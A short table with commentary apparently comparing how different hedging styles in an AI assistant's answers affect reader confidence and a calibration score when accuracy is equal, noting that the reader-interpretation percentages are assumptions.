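| How the assistant words its answers | Reader's confidence | Accuracy | Average score |
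| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges selectively | 90% in flat answers, 40% in hedged ones | 80% | 0.88 |
| Hedges everything with "probably" | 80% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Never hedges | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Hedges everything with "might" | 50% | 80% | 0.75 |

The assistants are equally accurate, but the selective one ranks first on the new score. Always saying "probably" scores better than never hedging, which supports the defence of constant hedging by a system that can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Always saying "might" scores worst, because readers end up doubting answers that are usually right. The percentages for "probably" and "might" are assumptions about how readers interpret those words, so anyone designing such a test would first have to measure this.
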